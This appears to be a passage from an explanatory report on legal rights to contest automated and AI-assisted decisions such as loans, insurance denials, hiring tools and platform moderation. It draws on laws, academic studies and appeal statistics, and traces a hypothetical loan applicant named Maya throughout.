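| EU (GDPR) | Yes, for decisions by software alone | The procedure actually applied, on request | Yes | Yes, if the company relies on a contract or consent |
| UK | Yes, for decisions by software alone | Information about the decision and its logic | Yes | Yes, for any significant decision by software alone |
| Colorado (from 2027) | Yes, also when a person decides with the technology's help | An account of the decision and the technology's role, after an unfavourable result | Yes | Yes, as far as commercially reasonable |
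| California (from 2027) | Yes, before use | The logic and how it led to the result, on request, without trade secrets | Yes, under the general privacy law | Through an appeal, if the company offers one in place of an opt-out |

A person refused a loan in the United States would probably get more from much older federal laws than from California's privacy law, which exempts most of the data that lenders collect under federal financial rules. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific main reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors, which the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate.

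These laws date from the 1970s and apply whether a person or a model made the decision. They would have helped Maya find the mistake about her repaid loan if it came from a credit bureau. They would not require the bank to reconsider her application after the bureau corrected the mistake, so she would have to apply again.

### The case for a right to contest, and for regulating the system instead

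Legislators can also try to prevent bad decisions by regulating whole systems through audits, impact assessments and testing. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), observe that American proposals then relied almost entirely on this approach and largely ignored calls to let individuals challenge decisions. They argue that the United States should consider a right to contest significant AI decisions, including those made by private companies.

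Kaminski and Urban start from the view that being able to challenge a decision with significant effects is a core principle of the rule of law. Due process has long given Americans this protection against the government. Kaminski and Urban see reason to extend it because companies now use algorithms to decide whom to hire or fire and what people may publish online. They also warn that staff may trust a machine too much and so give too little weight to people's objections. A company left to design its own appeals process might then reject most appeals without much thought.

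They therefore pay close attention to how a law sets up the process. They compare the GDPR with three other schemes, which cover credit card charges, copyright complaints about online material, and requests to remove search results. The schemes differ in how precisely they specify the procedure and the standard for judging a claim. The Fair Credit Billing Act, which governs disputed card charges, specifies both precisely. A customer has 60 days to object in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the matter within two billing cycles, and it can't demand the disputed amount in the meantime. Under the GDPR, Maya may contest a decision, but the law leaves most of the rest to the bank.

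A precise procedure can also favour one side. Under US copyright law, the procedure for removing material from platforms favours whoever complains first, because platforms protect themselves from liability by promptly removing the material, and the person who posted it has to object to get it back. People who contest AI decisions can face a similar disadvantage. None of the laws described here requires a bank to lend to Maya while it considers her objection, so she may have to go without the loan until it decides.

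Some critics would rather regulate the system because individual rights put the work on the people with the least time and knowledge. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made this case in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) and warned of a "transparency fallacy". People who receive an explanation may gain only the appearance of control, and many harms fall on groups in ways that no single member can see. Edwards and Veale put more hope in impact assessments, certification and building better systems from the start. Aziz Huq goes further in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Human reviewers make mistakes and have biases, so Huq thinks people would gain more from a right to a well-calibrated machine decision than from a right to a human one.

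Huq's argument holds against reviews in which a person only replaces one prediction with another, but it is weaker when the machine used wrong facts. Even a perfectly calibrated formula would have refused Maya based on a debt of 9,000 euros, so someone had to tell the bank that she actually owed 5,000.

Edwards and Veale are right that audits can find faults that individuals can't, and can correct them for everyone at once. But the quality of an audit depends on the regulator's access and budget, and a company that passes one may still get many individual cases wrong. Kaminski and Urban point out that the GDPR combines duties on organisations with rights for individuals, and they don't ask legislators to choose between the two. The Uber case shows how these can work together, since the regulator learned from drivers' complaints where to look. Colorado has moved in the opposite direction from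 the one Kaminski and Urban criticised in 2021, by dropping the duties of care and impact assessment while keeping the rights to correction and review. It will therefore depend more heavily on refused applicants to notice when a system is at fault.

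## Whether disclosure and explanation help people in practice

Laws that rely on people to challenge bad decisions work only if people notice those decisions and act. An explanation could help them do this, but it could also persuade them to accept a decision they should have challenged. A recent experiment about courts raises that possibility.

### When explanations reduce appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case decided with the help of AI. One group got no explanation, a second learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. According to a ResponseSource press release of 10 November 2026, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one.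 The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 in the second group, and 4.33 in the third.

The researchers think explanations raise trust mainly by making people feel that the court respects them, but feeling respected is no evidence that a ruling was right. A general explanation of how the AI works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation (0.93), even though it contains nothing about the individual case. Most of the drop is therefore unlikely to have come from people realising that the ruling in their own case was correct. They may reasonably have concluded that the method was reliable, but that would make them more willing to accept wrong rulings as well as right ones.

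The bank's letter about her existing debt could likewise persuade Maya to let the matter rest.

Fewer appeals would still be welcome if the ones people didn't file would have failed. But an explanation could also make people feel respected while leaving more errors uncorrected.

To find out whether it does, researchers would have to vary whether the ruling is right. Suppose 100 participants get a correct ruling and 100 get one with an error they could find in their papers, such as a wrong date. Without an explanation, 60 in each group appeal. With one, the total falls from 120 to 90, which could happen in very different ways:

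| Effect of the explanation | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against correct rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps people tell wrong rulings from right ones | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| It discourages everyone equally | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| It hides the errors | 30 | 60 | 90 |

An average intention to appeal can't distinguish these results. The experiment should also include a group that gets a friendly but empty explanation of the same length, to show how much of the effect comes from the content. Participants should have something at stake, such as a small fee to appeal and a payment if they win, because people often don't do what they say they would.

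*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) came closer to this design. It reports an experiment with more than 160 online workers that compared how well four kinds of explanation exposed unfairness. Some kinds were better at exposing a problem with the whole model, and others at exposing unfair treatment in a particular case. Some also raised people's confidence that the model was fair, which gives some support to Lipton's warning about explanations designed to satisfy people.

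The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose cases went through them.

### What makes a refusal seem fair

A chance to appeal can also make a decision seem fairer, whether or not the appeal would work. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested 24 versions of a story about a bank refusing someone a loan, with 267 participants. Some versions included an explanation, some said that a bank employee checked the cases the algorithm was unsure about, and some gave the applicant a way to appeal. The loan was for either a house or a holiday.

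The explanation, which listed how much each fact had counted and what would have changed the result, made people rate the information Kim received as much fairer. The chance to appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer, and ratings of the procedure predicted overall fairness more strongly than ratings of the information did. The employee's checks made no detectable difference, but this result applies to a limited kind of oversight in which most applications never reach a person. Many participants still asked for more human involvement.

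In some versions, Kim could object and send new information, which the same system would then assess. In others, a new human reviewer would decide again from the information already on file. Participants rated the two kinds of appeal about equally fair, but only the first would let Maya correct her debt. How fair an appeal seems is therefore a poor guide to whether it can correct a mistake.

Neither appeal made people feel that Kim had much say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's opportunity to express a view at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to send new information and −0.65 with a new reviewer. However, they were judging a stranger's refusal, and nobody in the study had to write an appeal or find an error. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) criticises most research for treating explanations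 as ends in themselves instead of examining whether they support the right to contest.

### What people want to know

Researchers have also asked people what they would need to challenge a decision. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each received a realistic letter, addressed to them by name, in which their city accused them of renting illegally, threatened a fine of up to 21,750 euros and said that an AI system had helped detect the case. The researchers based this system on one that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use.

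All 21 people wanted above all to know why the city suspected them. They were then shown a typical technical explanation, which listed how much each factor added to the risk, such as 3.87 for the street code and 2.5 for an anonymous report. It didn't satisfy them because it listed statistical influences, and they wanted to know which rule they had broken. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

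People who imagined having a licence knew they could simply send it in. Those who imagined that they had never rented out their home had a harder task, because it is difficult to prove that something didn't happen. Some of them started to question the system itself, but only in this situation. How much they wanted to know about it depended on what they could do with the answer. People who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the model worked, while those with experience of AI fairness wanted to question its data and development.

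Many participants wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to ask questions for them, and thought challenging the system would be more feasible as a group. Several objected to having to correct a mistake the city had made. A few wanted compensation for their time if they turned out to be innocent. The participants included four lawyers and five computer scientists, so the wish for outside help may be even stronger among people with less education.

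Explanations can also make people more confident than they should be. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people, recruited from a job agency and a housing complex for retirees, whether an organisation should adopt a particular system. One system predicted jobseekers' chances of employment, and the other was a health wristband for old people. A researcher answered participants' questions in person during two 15-minute periods. Participants became more confident in their decisions, but they had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how well they had understood it. Explaining a system by letter will probably work less well than answering questions in person.

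People who saw a system as risky asked why anyone wanted to use it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. Experts see a similar limit to technical explanations. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 specialists in AI regulation and design about a French system for detecting welfare fraud. The specialists stressed that explanations and appeals are ineffective if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values they are supposed to protect.

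### How many people appeal, and how many win

Most figures on real appeals come from fields where organisations have to report them, such as US health insurance. They cover decisions by people as well as by software. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*, by the health policy research group KFF, covers insurance that people buy through the federal website. KFF has also published figures on requests for approval before treatment in Medicare Advantage, the private version of public insurance for older and disabled Americans.

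In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users reasons when they restrict content, and all but small platforms must also let users complain for free. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body. The European Commission has published totals for these complaints and disputes.

| Setting | How many people challenged a decision | How many challenges succeeded |
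|---|---|---|
| US marketplace insurance, 2023 | Fewer than 1% of denied claims | 44% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 11.7% of 3.2 million denied requests | 81.7%, at least in part |
| Complaints to platforms in the EU, roughly the first two years | About 165 million, out of billions of decisions | About 30% |
| EU dispute bodies (Facebook, Instagram and TikTok), first half of 2025 | About 1,800 disputes | 52% of closed cases |

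Out of every 1,000 refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers, patients or their doctors appealed 117, and the insurers reversed about 96 of those, or 82%. This rate does not show how often insurers are wrong across all refusals, because nobody reviewed the other 883. If every refusal had been appealed, the insurers might have reversed anywhere from about 96 to about 979 of them, depending on how many of those 883 appeals would have succeeded.

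People who appeal are likely to have better cases than those who don't, because a patient whose doctor thinks the refusal is clearly wrong has more reason to persist. They may also have more time, money and help, which has little to do with whether they are right. The result of an appeal is also an imperfect measure of error, because an insurer may reverse a reasonable refusal after the doctor sends a missing document, or uphold a bad one because it is judging its own work.

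A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth shows how misleading the reversal rate among appeals can be. The plaintiffs alleged that an algorithm for predicting how long patients need care after leaving hospital had an error rate of over 90%, because over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. By their account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be about 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, leaving about 9,980 denials unchecked. UnitedHealth says that it doesn't use the tool to decide on coverage.

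A random sample avoids this problem. In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department examined 250 refusals of advance approval that large Medicare Advantage insurers had made in one week of June 2019. The reviewers concluded that 13% of such refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them. That rate is far lower than the success rate on appeal, although the years differ and an appeal can include new evidence. If the same rate had held in 2023, insurers would still have wrongly refused more than 400,000 requests.

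If only a few people appeal but many of them succeed, the organisation is making mistakes it can correct. That is a good reason to check the cases nobody appealed, although the success rate doesn't show how many of those are wrong. A low success rate doesn't show that a system is accurate either, since the people with the best cases may be the ones who gave up.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent dispute bodies in the EU, reported in 2025 that it had decided against platforms in more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. Many of these were default decisions, which it made because the platform hadn't sent it the disputed content, so they don't show whether the platform was right to remove the posts. Even a user who wins on the merits may gain little, because the dispute bodies can't force a platform to comply.

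The large number of complaints to platforms suggests that people are more willing to object when objecting is free and takes a few clicks. A person contesting a refused medical treatment usually has much more at stake, but may need a doctor's letter and several weeks.

### When employers decide whether the law applies

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The summary compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It could help a group of applicants show a pattern of unequal selection, but an applicant couldn't learn from it why an employer rejected her.

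*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how 155 student investigators searched for these disclosures at 391 employers and found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily all break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets that test, and outsiders can't see how they decided. As a result, nobody can tell from a missing summary whether an employer is exempt or in breach, which the researchers call "null compliance". An employer whose audit found a large difference between groups would have a reason to decide that its tool was exempt.

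The city left enforcement largely to complaints. In an audit published in December 2025, New York State's comptroller found that the responsible department had received only two in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators sent three quarters of the calls to the wrong place. We can therefore infer very little about compliance from the small number of complaints, especially because jobseekers who never get a notice don't know that software scored them.

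### What drivers learned from their own data

Drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola have used the GDPR's right of access more effectively, mostly with help. The campaign group Worker Info Exchange and a drivers' union supported requests for the data behind pay, ratings and dismissals, then took the companies to court in Amsterdam in 2020 when the answers were incomplete. In April 2023 an appeal court found that Uber had in effect let software dismiss several drivers for alleged fraud, because human involvement was little more than symbolic, and ordered the company to explain the decisions. Later that year another court imposed a penalty of 584,000 euros because Uber still hadn't given two drivers enough information.

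Access requests can also reveal patterns that no driver could find alone. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues pooled data that 258 British drivers had requested from Uber, covering about 1.5 million trips. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. The drivers were volunteers, so the averages may not hold for everyone, but the pooled data gave them evidence to use in pay negotiations.

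These drivers depended on organisations that could read the files, pay lawyers and wait for years. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 10 million euros, partly for making it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to request their data. This fine was separate from the much larger one for automated decisions. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, cites a European Trade Union Institute study predicting that the proposed changes to the GDPR will weaken workers' data rights.

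### Which obstacles information can remove

Some people don't challenge decisions because they don't know that they can. In a 2024 survey of insured Americans by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, fewer than half of those who believed they had received a wrong medical bill disputed it. The most common reason for not disputing a bill was being unsure of the right to do so. A clear sentence in the letter stating that right could help. Better access to evidence can help too. Stewart judged lack of access to evidence to be the main obstacle in about three quarters of 168 legal disputes over algorithms, and the lack of any explanation to be the main obstacle in only 7%. The 7% figure is probably too low, because people who get no reasons at all may never reach a court.

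Other obstacles remain even when people have the information. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala and colleagues, 2024) studied applicants for land deeds near Chennai in India and for subsidised housing around Boston. Neither process used algorithms, but applicants would face many of the same difficulties if they did. In India, applicants lost a day's income to travel to a government office, paid for copies of their documents, and sometimes heard that their application had never arrived. Around Boston, they generally had 10 days to answer a letter from the housing authority, sometimes while dealing with trauma or the loss of their home.

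Fear also stopped people from objecting. Residents of one Indian village said a local leader had passed them over for housing because they hadn't supported him in an election. A woman who had moved to the United States from El Salvador didn't want to appeal a refusal, because she was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to cause trouble. Her case manager persuaded her to appeal and guided her through it, and she won. Afterwards she said, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." She also said she wouldn't appeal again.

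Her case shows that someone can win without an explanation if a person she trusts understands the decision for her. It also suggests that a better letter would not have been enough. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) similarly argues that legal duties and technical transparency may not enable people to contest decisions if these measures ignore the social side of doing so.

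People may also be right to expect that an appeal is pointless if the organisation judges itself. More information can't make a biased reviewer impartial, though it can make the bias easier to prove. Medicare Advantage deals with this by requiring insurers to forward a case to an independent reviewer when they uphold their own refusal. The patient doesn't have to file anything more, which also saves time and lessens the fear of causing trouble.

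An organisation can also reduce the need for appeals by doing more before it decides. *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of the housing study, proposes that an algorithm ask for more information when a case is close to the threshold, and that organisations ask applicants whether they want someone to help them. Maya's score was close enough that the algorithm would probably have asked her for more information, but this check could miss a larger error. If the bank had recorded her debt as 20 instead of 5, she would have scored 35, and her case wouldn't have looked close.
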